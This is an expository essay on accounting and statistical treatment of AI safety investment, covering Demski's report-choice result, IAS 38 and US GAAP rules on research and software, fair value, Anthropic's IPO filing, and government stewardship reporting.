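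A reader's beliefs can change which report she prefers, even when her aim stays the same. Leila is thinking of buying a share that will gain her $10 if the tools last and the risk is low, and lose her $10 otherwise. She puts the chance that the tools last at 90% and the chance of low risk at 60%, and thinks the two are unrelated. Without a report, she would buy the share and expect to gain 80 cents. The durability report would raise her expected gain to $1.80, and the risk report would raise it to $4.80. The risk report helps her more because she is already fairly sure the tools will last. If she swapped the two probabilities, the durability report would be the one that raised her expected gain to $4.80.

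A report of both durability and incident risk contains more information than the durability report, but Ines gains nothing from it. If she had to pay any part of the cost of measuring incident risk, she would prefer the durability report.

### Arrow's theorem and the missing income measure

Zhang (2021), in *A basic theory of financial reporting*, describes Demski's result as showing that different parties cannot agree on accounting choices. This makes it sound like the economist Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining several people's rankings into one. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. He proved that, with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no such rule can simultaneously respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and prevent any single person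 from dictating the result.

Readers can't always settle on a reporting standard by majority vote. Suppose an investor ranks a spending report first, a durability report second and a risk report third. A regulator ranks durability first, risk second and spending third, and an employee ranks risk first, spending second and durability third. Two of the three prefer spending to durability, two prefer durability to risk, and two prefer risk to spending, so for each report, a majority prefers one of the others.

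Demski's result holds even with one reader and two reports. Leila has nobody to disagree with, yet no criterion that ignores her beliefs can determine which report she should choose. Finding out what she believes and what she has to decide would solve her problem, but not Arrow's, because his theorem already takes everyone's ranking as known. A standard setter can avoid Arrow's result only by giving up one of his conditions, for example by comparing how strongly people care or by putting one group first. The IASB puts one group first by writing its framework mainly for investors and lenders.

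Beaver and Demski's argument about income rests on yet another premise, that some claims have no market, so owners may value the same plan differently. New markets, or traded assets that reproduce the plan's payments, can remove that problem, but they do not make the durability report as fine as the risk report. If Ruth were the company's only owner, her valuations would give a consistent measure of income, but she would still have to know her next decision before choosing between the two reports.

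### Attempts to save a best standard

The Australian accounting theorist Raymond Chambers replied to Demski in 1976 that if the proof held, honest people would have to stop pretending that accounting was a reasoned discipline, and universities should drop it. He conceded that accountants had not yet agreed on an ideal, but pointed out that chemists had also disagreed about combustion two centuries earlier and later settled the question.

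Comparing reports with an ideal one does not settle which is better for Ines and Tomas, who already agree about the facts. In his reply, Demski described Chambers as believing that one form of accounting is better than all others, and that people should choose between inferior forms by how close they come to it. Suppose the ideal report separates all four states. The durability and risk reports each merge the states into two pairs, and comparing them with the ideal does not show which pairing does less harm.

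A discipline can be worth teaching even if it offers no universal prescription. Christensen and Demski's *Introduction* (2017) compares accountants to dieticians, who know a lot about nutrition but do not prescribe exactly what everyone should eat. On this view, theory can organise the choice of a report, but making that choice takes professional judgement.

In 1977, B. E. Cushing proposed a more modest definition of the best standard. He called an accounting principle optimal if every user could expect at least as large a payoff from it as from any alternative, with the principles for all other disputed questions held fixed. By that test, neither of the two reports is optimal, but a free report of both facts might be. According to Mary Bejan's comment on the article, Cushing argued that if people are rational and the information is public, only the users of financial statements need to be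 considered.

That leaves out whoever pays for the report. Public information can also harm a user who would ignore it, because other people act on it. Suppose an incident would cost Tomas's hospitals $1 million, and its chance is 10% if the risk is high and 2% if it is low. Before the report, an insurer that considers high and low risk equally likely could break even by charging $60,000. After the report, the price becomes $100,000 or $20,000. If Tomas has already made his decision about the system, he may prefer the certain $60,000 and wish the report had come later. Zhang cites several works from the 1970s that found similar gaps between the private and social value of information.

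Cushing's condition that all other principles stay fixed raises a further problem, which Michael Bromwich examined in 1980. Standard setters often deal with one part of the accounts at a time, producing what he called partial standards. He found that this approach gives an individual the best overall set of information only under fairly restrictive conditions, so standards that affect one another need to be considered together.

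Suppose Leila now thinks the tools are as likely to last as not, and the risk is as likely to be low as high. A durability report alone is worth nothing to her, because even if it shows that the tools will last, the share is still an even bet. A risk report alone is also worth nothing. With both reports, she can buy only when the tools will last and the risk is low, and her expected gain is $2.50. A committee that considered the reports one by one would reject both.

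Bromwich saw some promise in separable utility functions, which divide a person's overall satisfaction into parts that can be considered separately. If one person made both Ines's decision and Tomas's, and cared only about the total gain, the durability report would add $1 million and the risk report $200,000, whether or not the other report existed. The two amounts are independent because each fact affects only one decision and is not evidence about the other fact.

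### Whether a measurement basis is a partition

Zhang raises a different objection, to the way Demski set up the problem. He argues that when standard setters choose between recording an asset at its original cost and at fair value, they are choosing which attribute of the asset to report, not how finely to divide a set of states. Following Chambers, he thinks all users could conceivably agree on the relevant attribute.

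The choice of measurement basis still determines a partition, because each basis assigns a figure to every state and groups the states that share a figure. Suppose a developer records its test suite at cost and writes off a third of that cost every year, whatever happens. A reader who knows the cost and the rule can predict every later figure, so the figures leave all the remaining states in one group. An estimate of fair value would separate some of them if it fell whenever the tests stopped working.

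The point about agreement is stronger, at least among readers making the same kind of decision. Zhang's own theory concerns investors deciding whether to supply money to a company in return for future gains. They need to know how much investors have put in and how much value the company has produced with it. He concludes that balance sheets should in principle show every asset the company has spent money to obtain, physical or not, at the cost of buying or developing it. A test suite would therefore appear at what it cost to build. But he reaches this conclusion by specifying the readers and their decision, which Demski's theorem allows. His model also assumes perfect capital markets and managers who act in investors' interests, and it does not cover what a regulator should ask for.

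### Income as a message

Beaver and Demski proposed treating reported income as an economical message about the company and judging it by what readers learn from it. *The Accounting System as an Information Channel* works through an example. A company buys equipment for 25,000 and sells a different product in each of three years. The prices of the first and third products may each be high or low, which gives four possible states. In the first year, the company takes in 5,700 in cash after paying for labour if the first price is high, and 4,200 if it is low. Subtracting a fixed depreciation charge of, say, 2,400 leaves income of 3,300 or 1,800, so readers learn nothing from the income figure that they couldn't learn from the cash figure.

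Now suppose that managers learn the third price in the first year, and that they must record an extra charge if the first price is high but the third will be low. With an extra charge of 1,000, income in that state is 2,300. Anyone who sees this figure learns two years early that the third price will be low. A charge of 500 would work equally well, because readers only need to tell the states apart. Even a charge of 1,500, which would reduce income to 1,800, the same as when the first price is low, would work for readers who also see the cash figure.

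To interpret a company's reported figures, readers must understand its business and know its accounting method. Readers with this knowledge learn nothing from a depreciation schedule that the company follows mechanically, whether it spreads a cost over 10 years or 50.

One reason to capitalise safety tests, even when nobody can say what they are worth, is that a departure from the planned write-downs can be informative. Suppose the small developer described earlier had capitalised its $150 test suite. If a new model learned to recognise the tests in the second year, the accountant could write off the remaining $100 at once, and readers would learn that something had gone wrong. If she had expensed the full $150 in the first year, there would be nothing left to write off. A note in *The Accounting System as an Information Channel* makes the same point about goodwill, the amount a company pays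 for another business above the value of its identifiable assets.

Managers may be slow to record bad news about their own work. Christensen distinguishes what managers report about themselves from hard information, whose content nobody can dispute. Without hard information, people cannot base contracts on managers' claims, because managers would say whatever suited them. Hard information helps only if it is statistically related to the claim. Audited records of chip-hours could expose a developer that falsely claimed to have monitored all its models' work, but an audited salary total would reveal little about whether its tests detect dangerous behaviour. Christensen thinks annual accounts arrive too late to contain much news and are more useful for checking what managers said earlier in the year.

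### What the message view asks of a safety report

Under the message view, a developer must say who will use each figure and for what decision, and explain the method well enough for those readers to interpret the figure. Suppose a developer reports that its safety share of compute rose from 10% to 12.5%. It might have increased safety work from 10 units to 12.5 out of a constant total of 100, kept safety work at 10 units while cutting the total to 80, or relabelled 2.5 units of other work as safety. Readers can't tell which from the percentages alone. Publishing total compute before and after the change would show whether the total was cut, and publishing the rules for classifying work, with any changes to them, would expose the relabelling.

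Readers also lose information when a company combines unlike things. Christensen shows that the sum of two noisy readings preserves more of what readers want to know when both measure the same quantity than when they measure unrelated ones. By that reasoning, a developer could sensibly combine two tests of the same hacking ability, but adding a hacking score to a biology score would make both harder to judge.

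The trade-off is that, under the message view, the figures can't be taken to show what safety work is worth. *Introduction* calls accounting an "abject failure" if its purpose is valuation, because accounting values almost never match economic ones. Sundem (2007), in *A Note on the Information Perspective and the Conceptual Framework*, draws on this distinction to suggest that standard setters reconsider whether their objective should be to measure wealth. Under the message view, a larger safety figure would mean only that some states of the world had become more likely and others less, not that a company was safer or its owners richer.

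This view also implies that no single test of quality works for every reader. Standard setters still use general criteria, now chiefly relevance and faithful representation, which means that information is complete, neutral and free from error. But Christensen (2010), in *Conceptual frameworks of accounting from an information perspective*, argues that such criteria do not adequately combine the demands of different users. For example, a forecast of incident risk may be more relevant than a count of tests but harder to keep free from bias and error, and the criteria don't settle how much of one quality to give up for the other. Even similar uses can call for different information. *Introduction* notes that information that helps investors value a company can do harm when owners use it to judge managers.

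Zhang complains that theorists who model accounts as a signal treat the contents of the financial report as a "black box" and don't link the signal to particular items. The complaint is fair, because almost any scale that readers can decode satisfies the theory, so it offers little help in drafting a line of the accounts. The theory also assumes sophisticated readers who revise their probabilities systematically. An investment analyst may come close to that, but a member of the public who sees a safety share of 12.5% probably won't know which states of the world it rules out.

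## How company accounts treat assets without market prices

Under accounting rules, companies mostly don't estimate the value of assets that have no market price. A company that builds such an asset either records the cost as an expense immediately or records the asset at cost. It estimates a value mainly when it buys another business or owes money under certain financial contracts. The same test suite can therefore appear in the accounts at nothing, at cost or at an estimated value, depending on how the company obtained it.

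### Research and development under the international rules

The IASB's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* (1998) sets the international accounting rules for assets without physical form. A company must control an intangible asset, and the asset must be identifiable, meaning that the company could separate it and sell, license or rent it, or that it comes from a contract or another legal right. To go on the balance sheet, the asset must also have probable benefits and a measurable cost. The board's framework counts something as an asset even if the benefit is unlikely, so a test suite can meet the definition and still be missing from the accounts.

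The standard divides each project into research and development. Research is planned investigation in search of new knowledge. Development applies existing knowledge to the design of a new or much improved product, process or system before anyone starts to use it. According to the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, companies expense all research and capitalise development that meets specified criteria. The company must show that:

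- finishing the asset is technically feasible;
- it intends to finish the asset and use or sell it;
- it is able to use or sell it;
- the asset will probably produce economic benefits, which for an asset it will use itself means showing that the asset is useful;
- it has the technical, financial and other resources to finish the job;
- it can reliably measure what it spends on development.

A company that passes all six tests must capitalise its costs from that point on. If it fails one, or cannot tell where research ended and development began, it must expense them. According to IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets*, a company may not later turn an expense into an asset. A developer that expensed its test suite in the first year could not capitalise that cost after a new law made such suites compulsory. According to ICAEW's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, companies expense the cost of most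 intangible assets they create themselves.

A capitalised asset normally stays in the accounts at cost less amortisation. The company may revalue it only if there is an active market, where such assets trade often enough to provide ongoing prices. IAS 38 gives taxi and fishing licences as possible examples, and excludes patents and trademarks because each one is unique. A private test suite has no such market, so the company can never record it at more than cost.

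### US rules for research and software

US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes. In 1974 the FASB decided that companies should expense development as well as research. It reasoned that the benefits of any single project were highly uncertain, and that nobody had shown a direct link between research spending and later revenue. A company can still capitalise equipment it buys for research if the equipment has another future use, so a general-purpose chip goes on the balance sheet even if only researchers use it. The company must also disclose its total research and development expense for the year.

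Software that a company builds for its own use comes under separate rules. These used to divide a project into stages, so that companies expensed early planning, capitalised most coding and testing, and expensed training and maintenance. But many programmers now plan, code and test in short repeated cycles, which makes the stages hard to tell apart. The FASB removed them in September 2025, in Accounting Standards Update 2025-06. Under the amended rules, a company starts to capitalise once its managers have authorised the project and committed the money, and it is probable that the software will be finished and used as intended. Companies must apply the change in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027 and may adopt it sooner.

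Completion does not count as probable while there is significant uncertainty about the development work, either because the software depends on novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet shown to work, or because the company is still making large changes to what the software must do. A filter that blocks a list of web addresses would easily meet this test, but a monitor that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception would probably not meet it until engineers had shown that it worked. By then, they might have spent most of the money.

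The software rules also exclude software that a company develops for use in a particular research and development project. The company must expense it even if it has other uses. If two teams wrote nearly identical test programs, one for a research project and the other for checking every model before release, only the second team's costs could become an asset.

### Fair value when nothing trades

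When an asset has no market, an accountant who needs its fair value must estimate what a buyer would pay. She can base the estimate on the cost of replacing the asset or on the money it would earn or save. Under accounting rules, she must use quoted prices for identical assets if she can, then other market data, and the company's own assumptions only when neither is available.

Suppose a test suite would save a buyer $3 million a year in fees to outside testers. If the suite lasts four years and the buyer wants a 10% return, it is worth about $9.5 million. If the buyer expects it to last only two years, because new models will then recognise the tests, it is worth about $5.2 million. There is no market price to show which lifetime is right, and the engineers who built the suite know the most about how long it will last.

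Fair value gives the accountant a single figure even when the owners disagree. Ruth and Omar valued the same safety asset at $50 and $20, but the accountant would record an estimate of what an imagined buyer would pay for it, which might match neither figure.

These estimates enter the accounts when one company buys another. The buyer must record the target's identifiable assets at fair value, and the rest of the price becomes goodwill. The IASB assumes that the benefits of a purchased intangible always pass the probability test, because fair value already allows for the chance of failure. A one-in-five chance of receiving $50 million, for example, might be worth about $10 million. The same reasoning would apply to an asset that a company built itself. The board acknowledged a general inconsistency between requiring probable benefits and measuring assets at fair value. Geoffrey Whittington,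 the only one of the fourteen board members to vote against the 2004 version, objected that purchased intangibles should face the same probability test as all others.

That version still made an exception for purchased rights that a company could not value reliably, for instance if nobody had ever traded similar ones and the estimate would depend on variables that could not be measured. The board later dropped this exception because it had concluded that a separate estimate gives readers better information than a larger goodwill figure, even when the estimate takes a great deal of judgement.

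### A paper, a test suite, a monitor and a purchased firm

The table applies these rules to four kinds of safety investment. The US column uses the 2025 software amendments.

| Item | International rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Expense | Expense |
| Evaluation suite built in-house | Expense the research; capitalise development that passes all six tests | Expense if built for a particular research project; otherwise capitalise qualifying software costs |
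| Monitoring system built in-house | Capitalise development that passes all six tests; expense running costs | Capitalise once funding is committed and completion is probable; expense running costs |
| Purchased evaluation firm | Identifiable assets at fair value, the rest as goodwill | Identifiable assets at fair value, the rest as goodwill |

The research paper is the simplest case. The developer expenses the researchers' pay and the rented compute, and records no asset for their findings. A paper showing that a popular training method makes models deceptive could be worth more to the company than a building, but companies usually can't count published know-how as an asset.

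The accountant has more to decide about the evaluation suite. Finding out whether a set of tasks can reveal hacking ability is research, while writing 400 tasks to a settled design looks more like development. To capitalise the development work under IAS 38, the developer would have to show that the suite is useful to it, which is easier if a law or its own written policy requires such tests before a release. It would also need timesheets that separate building the suite from using it. Under the US rules, the programs that run the tests are software, but biologists' fees for writing the questions may not count as a software cost.

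A monitoring system resembles the billing and security software that companies already capitalise. The developer can record the cost of building it as an asset, but must expense the compute that runs it, the pay of staff who read its alerts, and the cost of training those staff, however long they stay.

Suppose the developer pays $50 million for a firm that tests AI models. The developer values the firm's test suite at $9.5 million, its customer contracts at $6 million, and its cash and equipment at $4.5 million. The remaining $30 million is goodwill, which includes the value of having a practised team already in place. If the developer had hired the same people one at a time and had them write the same tests, its balance sheet might show nothing for the team or the tests.

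If the whole team resigns a month later, the goodwill may not change. Listed companies do not amortise goodwill, but they check at least once a year whether the part of the business it belongs to is still worth its recorded amount. A large developer would probably include the testing firm in a much more valuable business, whose other activities would hide the loss.

### One example under both methods

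Suppose a developer has revenue of 1,000 a year and other costs of 700, and a test suite costs 100 and lasts four years. The table shows the developer's income if it buys one suite, if it buys a new suite every year, and if its yearly spending on suites starts at 100 and grows by 50% a year.

| Spending on suites | Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 once | Expense | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
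| 100 once | Capitalise | 275 | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| 100 every year | Expense | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 every year | Capitalise | 275 | 250 | 225 | 200 |
| 100, growing 50% a year | Expense | 200 | 150 | 75 | −37.5 |
| 100, growing 50% a year | Capitalise | 275 | 237.5 | 181.3 | 96.9 |

With a single purchase, total income is 1,100 either way, but expensing makes the second year look better than the first even though the business has not changed.

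With steady spending, both methods give the same income from the fourth year on, because the developer that capitalises then charges a quarter of the cost of each of four suites. Its balance sheet also shows an asset of 150, made up of three-quarters of the cost of the newest suite, half the cost of the one before and a quarter of the cost of the one before that. The developer that expenses records no asset, so it appears to earn the same income from less wealth.

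The gap in income lasts as long as spending keeps growing. In the fourth year the developer spends 337.5 on new suites. If it expenses them, it charges the full amount and reports a loss, whereas if it capitalises them, it charges 203.1, a quarter of its total spending over the four years, and reports a profit. This pattern is the most realistic of the three for fast-growing AI developers.

The methods also differ when spending stops. Suppose the developer that spent 100 every year buys nothing in the fifth year. Under expensing, its income rises from 200 to 300 that year. Under capitalising, it rises to 225 and reaches 300 only in the eighth year, after the developer has charged off the last of its old suites. Capitalising therefore delays much of the rise in reported income that comes from cutting safety spending. It can also hide the fact that tests have stopped working, because income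 will look healthy for years if the accountant assumes a four-year life and the tests fail after one.

### Evidence on capitalising research

Researchers have tested whether capitalised figures would help investors, mostly with data on commercial research. In *The Capitalization, Amortization, and Value-Relevance of R&D* (1996), Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis estimated from a large sample of US companies that research spending raised operating income for roughly five to nine years, depending on the industry. They recalculated each company's profit and book value as if it had capitalised its research, and found that the adjustments helped to explain share prices and returns. Companies with more research capital also had higher share returns afterwards, either because investors had undervalued the research or because they wanted extra return for its risk.

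In *Capitalization versus Expensing* (2002), S. P. Kothari, Ted Laguerre and Andrew Leone compared the risk of spending on research with that of spending on physical assets such as factories, measuring how much companies' earnings varied over the next five years. Research spending was associated with far more variable earnings. Eli Amir, Yanling Guan and Gilad Livne later found that this difference held only in industries where research spending was large relative to physical investment.

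These findings are compatible, because research can pay off well on average and still fail often. Supporters and opponents of capitalisation disagree about how uncertain an asset on the balance sheet should be allowed to be. Supporters can point to the average benefit, which expensing treats as zero, and opponents can point to the failures.

Barker and Penman (2013), in *Moving the Conceptual Framework Forward*, argue that uncertainty should determine what goes on the balance sheet. They criticise the IASB's framework for defining assets by their expected benefits without considering how likely those benefits are to fall short. Without uncertainty, a company could charge each cost in the same period as the revenue it produced, which is called matching. When revenue is uncertain, nobody can know the correct amortisation schedule in advance, so perfect matching is impossible. Barker and Penman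 want standard setters to consider how each decision about the balance sheet will affect later income statements.

In their view, leaving an uncertain asset off the balance sheet gives investors useful information, because it separates what the company can count on from what it hopes for. But it also distorts the income statement. The developer in the example reports income of 200 in the year it buys its test suite and 300 in each year it uses the suite. Investors then have to judge the missing asset by the income it produces later. That works for a drug that sells, but a test suite may never produce visible income, even if it prevents a disaster.

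The statistical studies have the same limitation. Lev and Sougiannis measured benefits that appear in a company's own operating income, so their method would miss most of the harm that safety work prevents. Kothari and colleagues' measure also fits safety work poorly, because a good safeguard could make a company's earnings steadier by preventing expensive accidents, even if nobody knew beforehand whether it would work.

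Investors can do some of the capitalising themselves. Lev and Sougiannis built their estimates from the research totals that US companies must publish, and an analyst who prefers a four-year life to a seven-year one can recalculate the figures. She can do the same for safety investment only if the company reports a separate total for it each year. Otherwise, even if the company switched from expensing to capitalising, it would include safety research in a larger asset called development or software, and she still could not tell how much of that asset was safety research.

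### Attempts to change the rules

The IASB began a comprehensive review of its rules on intangible assets in 2024. That December, the FASB asked companies, investors and auditors whether and how it should change the American rules on which intangibles to record. By the end of 2025, neither board had published a proposal to replace its general rules. The FASB's software amendments are much narrower and leave the 1974 rule on research in place.

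Another FASB change, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, requires listed US companies to break down the main expense lines of their income statements in financial years beginning after 15 December 2026. Readers will be able to see how much of a company's research expense was employee pay, depreciation or amortisation. These categories describe what the company bought, so the salaries of safety researchers will go into the same total as those of colleagues who make models more capable.

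### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, shows how unevenly accounting rules apply fair value. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Of this, $72.4 billion came from revaluing financial instruments that investors could convert into shares. The operating loss, which reflects the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

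Suppose an investor lends a company $100 in return for a note that will turn into one share, and the estimated value of a share then rises from $100 to $250. The company now owes something worth $250, so it records a $150 loss, although it pays no cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic's charges of this kind were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) reports that the charge for 2026 had reached $94.3 billion by the end of September.

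Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a real expense in some senses but not others, and suggests treating the notes as if investors had already converted them. The existing shareholders do give something up, because the noteholder gets a $250 share for $100. Anthropic became more valuable because of its models, its customers and the skill of its staff. But it built most of these itself and cannot record them as assets at their current value, so its accounts show the noteholders' share of the increase as a charge and omit the increase itself. If a breakthrough in safety research persuaded investors that Anthropic was worth more, its accounts would show the cost of the research and then a further loss on the notes.

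Anthropic gave no comparable figure for its spending on safety research in the draft IPO filing that Reuters reviewed in September (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that the returns on them were unclear, though it also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI systems. The Indian Express adds that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A company that is unsure of the returns would struggle to show the probable benefits that IAS 38 requires, so the warning is at least consistent with expensing the work.

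According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the public version followed on 26 October after five confidential amendments, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results and filled in most of the remaining blanks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing as the three main costs in the public filing. Safety work can fall under more than one of them. Research on a new alignment method belongs in research and development, while a classifier that screens customers' requests may be part of the cost of serving them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports a separate compute total of $18.8 billion for the nine months to September, but Anthropic manages its compute as a single resource shared by all these uses, so the total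 does not show how much went to safety.

The November amendment added wording about safety. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a warning that the company might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatic progress due to AI. The warning concerns the pace of research and doesn't include an amount spent on safety. But the same filing singles out a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, because it helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit into a loss.

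How Anthropic obtains its chips also affects what a safety total in dollars would mean. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the company used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases the equipment itself, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and treats these leases more like investments, spreading their cost over time. The reported cost of the same safety experiment could therefore change from one year to the next because Anthropic paid for the chips differently. The leased chips also count as assets, unlike most of the knowledge researchers gain by using them.

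Some costs of safety appear in the filing only as a risk to future revenue. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Not all of these violations were dangerous, but if Anthropic had caught the customers sooner, its accounts would have shown lower revenue and no matching entry for safety.

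## How governments account for investment that is never sold

Governments pay for roads, schools and basic research without expecting to sell them, so government accountants have long dealt with investment that has no market price. Companies mostly expense research, but national statisticians count it as an asset and value it at cost. For about two decades, US federal agencies reported research spending twice, once as an expense and once as an investment. China requires companies in dangerous industries to set aside money for safety by formula and to report the unspent part on its own line in their accounts.

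### Research in the national accounts

National accounts are the statistics a country uses to calculate its gross domestic product (GDP). Most countries follow an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). Before its 2008 edition, the SNA treated a company's research as a running cost, like electricity. According to UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, the UN Statistical Commission decided in 2007 to count research as capital formation, meaning investment in assets that producers use for more than a year. The decision leaves out human capital, so the skills researchers gain from their work are not counted as investment.

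The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) says that most research is used by the organisation that carries it out, so it has no observable market value. By convention, statisticians value such research at the sum of its costs, including the cost of research that failed. If a public laboratory that studies AI models spends £8 million on pay and £3 million on rented compute in a year, and its equipment loses £1 million in value through wear, statisticians would value its research output at £12 million, regardless of what it found.

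European rules add a mark-up for profit when a company does research for its own use, but not when a government body does, so the same work could be recorded at a higher value in a company. The United Nations notes that the 2025 SNA applies the sum-of-costs method more consistently, and that this change alone may have a significant effect on GDP.

To compare one year with another, statisticians remove the effect of rising prices, which they call deflating. If the laboratory employs the same people and rents the same compute in its second year, but pay and prices rise by 5%, its costs rise to £12.6 million. Dividing by 1.05 gives £12 million again. Statisticians then add each year's research to a stock that wears out at an assumed rate:

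stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year + new research

At a depreciation rate of 20% a year, the laboratory's stock is £12 million after one year and 0.8 × 12 + 12 = £21.6 million after two. Because the rate is an average for research of a given kind, the stock would still be £21.6 million if a new AI model learned to recognise every test the laboratory had written.

### Why better research looks the same

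A statistician who deflates by the price of inputs cannot detect a laboratory becoming more productive. Suppose the laboratory uses x units of staff time and compute in some year, at a price of w per unit, and the price in the first year was w₀. Its costs are wx, and the price index is w ÷ w₀. Output at constant prices is therefore

wx ÷ (w ÷ w₀) = w₀x

The method fixes output per unit of input at w₀ in every year. If ten engineers write 100 tests in one year and, with better tools, 400 in the next, the laboratory's recorded output does not change. If the laboratory instead lets five engineers go and the other five still write 100 tests, its recorded output falls with the payroll. Two laboratories with the same staff have the same recorded output, even if one wastes half its staff's time.

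Statisticians can adjust the price index by assuming that researchers become more productive at the same rate as everyone else. The accounts then include a productivity gain, but because the gain is assumed, it would be the same however productive a laboratory was.

Some of the gain from commercial research appears later, when companies sell better products, but this is less likely with safety research. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2025) states that its research statistics measure the work done in a period, not the future value of the discoveries.

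Even so, the sum of costs lets governments compare research investment across countries and decades, using records that already exist. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, takes business costs from an annual survey and central government costs from the Treasury's accounting system. A large cut in research spending would appear as a fall in investment, whereas a company that expenses its research reports higher profit when it makes the same cut.

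### Data and AI in the 2025 revision

The 2025 SNA adds data to the list of assets. *Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft of the new chapter, defines a data asset as information that somebody produces by observing things and recording them digitally, and that brings an economic benefit when used in production. Most organisations collect their own data, so statisticians again value it at the cost of production, including the cost of planning the collection and gaining access to whatever the organisation observes.

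The draft does not count records as assets if an organisation generates them as a by-product and gets no direct benefit from them. A developer's archive of conversations in which its model misbehaved could therefore count as an asset if engineers used it to improve a monitor, but not if nobody read it. If a producer uses data only once, to develop another intangible product, the draft allows the cost of the data to be included in that product's value.

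The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Toward Economics Statistics On* estimates that counting organisations' own data as an asset raises average measured growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year, even though companies collected the same data either way.

The draft groups AI with software and places both in a broader class with data and databases. The OECD says there is still no standard definition of investment in AI. A model that writes advertisements and a model that monitors it for signs of deception would fall under the same heading, so the new edition will make investment in AI somewhat more visible but will not show safety investment separately.

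### Stewardship investment in US federal accounts

The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) recommends accounting rules for the US government. FASAB's *Supplementary Stewardship Reporting* (SFFAS 8) applied to agencies' financial years from late 1997. Agencies had to charge research as an expense in their main accounts and list the same spending in a supplement as a "stewardship investment", made for the long-term benefit of the nation.

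The supplement gave the full cost of each major programme for the current year and the four years before it. Full cost included grants, salaries, overheads and a share of the cost of the agency's buildings. When a grant had two purposes, such as medical education and medical research at a teaching hospital, the agency had to estimate how much went to each. If it couldn't, it had to report the whole grant under its main purpose, so a $10 million grant that was roughly 55% research could appear as $10 million of research.

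To keep calling research an investment, an agency's managers were supposed to provide evidence of results by the third year. FASAB distinguished outputs, such as the number of projects started, completed or abandoned, from outcomes, which compare a programme's results with its purpose. It accepted that research outcomes usually could not be quantified, so it asked for a short account of the year's main discoveries, new applications and progress. If outcomes would take years to emerge, agencies could report only outputs in the meantime.

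This arrangement let readers compare spending with results without anyone having to value the results. It also left agencies largely free to choose what to report. They decided which discoveries to describe, and an agency with no outcomes to report could keep reporting the number of papers instead.

The same standard used other methods for property that is hard to value. For monuments and museum collections, agencies reported the number of items, additions, withdrawals and physical condition, but no monetary value. They also expensed weapons and spacecraft. FASAB saw little point in depreciating equipment that might be destroyed in use or become obsolete early, a description that could also fit a test suite for AI models. FASAB later moved military equipment back among ordinary assets, according to a staff paper by Loughan (2005) in *Stewardship Investments Project*.

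### Why FASAB withdrew the requirement

FASAB had to decide how thoroughly auditors should check the supplement. Putting the information in the notes to the accounts would have required a full audit, which the board thought might not suit physical counts and projections. The existing category for supplementary information got only a light review. FASAB therefore created a category in between and left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the General Accounting Office to write the audit procedures.

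According to FASAB's *Stewardship Investments*, some readers took the word "supplementary" to mean that the information was of secondary importance, the opposite of what the board intended. The board began to move this information into other parts of the accounts, and by 2005 only the investment figures were left in the supplementary category. Several board members wanted to consider dropping those too, because agencies already reported the information elsewhere, but the board put the question on hold. A 1993 law required annual reports on performance, and Loughan notes that the government had also started to score programmes, including 84 research programmes in three years.

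Agencies also struggled to produce the figures. Fourteen years after the standard took effect, the US defence department's *Financial Management Regulation* (2011) stated that most of the department's financial systems could not yet fully support the required reporting.

FASAB returned to the question in 2018 and abolished the category the following year. Its *Omnibus Amendments 2019* (2019) explains that readers may define investment more broadly than the standard did, and that they preferred the cash figures OMB already published each year. Most of the 11 respondents agreed with the proposal. Those who disagreed argued that a separate category drew attention to spending with long-term benefits.

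Respondents also said they had not seen readers use the information. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the responses came from preparers, auditors and professional associations, many of whom stood to save work. But the preference for OMB's figures is hard to dismiss, because few people will consult a second set of numbers that has no clear audit status and overlaps with one they already have.

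Despite these reasons, agencies may voluntarily report research as an investment. In February 2025, FASAB agreed on a scope and definition for new rules on intangible assets.

### China's work safety funds

Chinese law requires some companies to set aside money for safety. The current rules, *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* ("Measures for Setting Aside and Using Enterprise Work Safety Expenses"), cover coal mines, construction, transport, fireworks, power stations and other hazardous industries. A company must calculate the amount by formula, charge it to its costs, and use it only to improve safety conditions.

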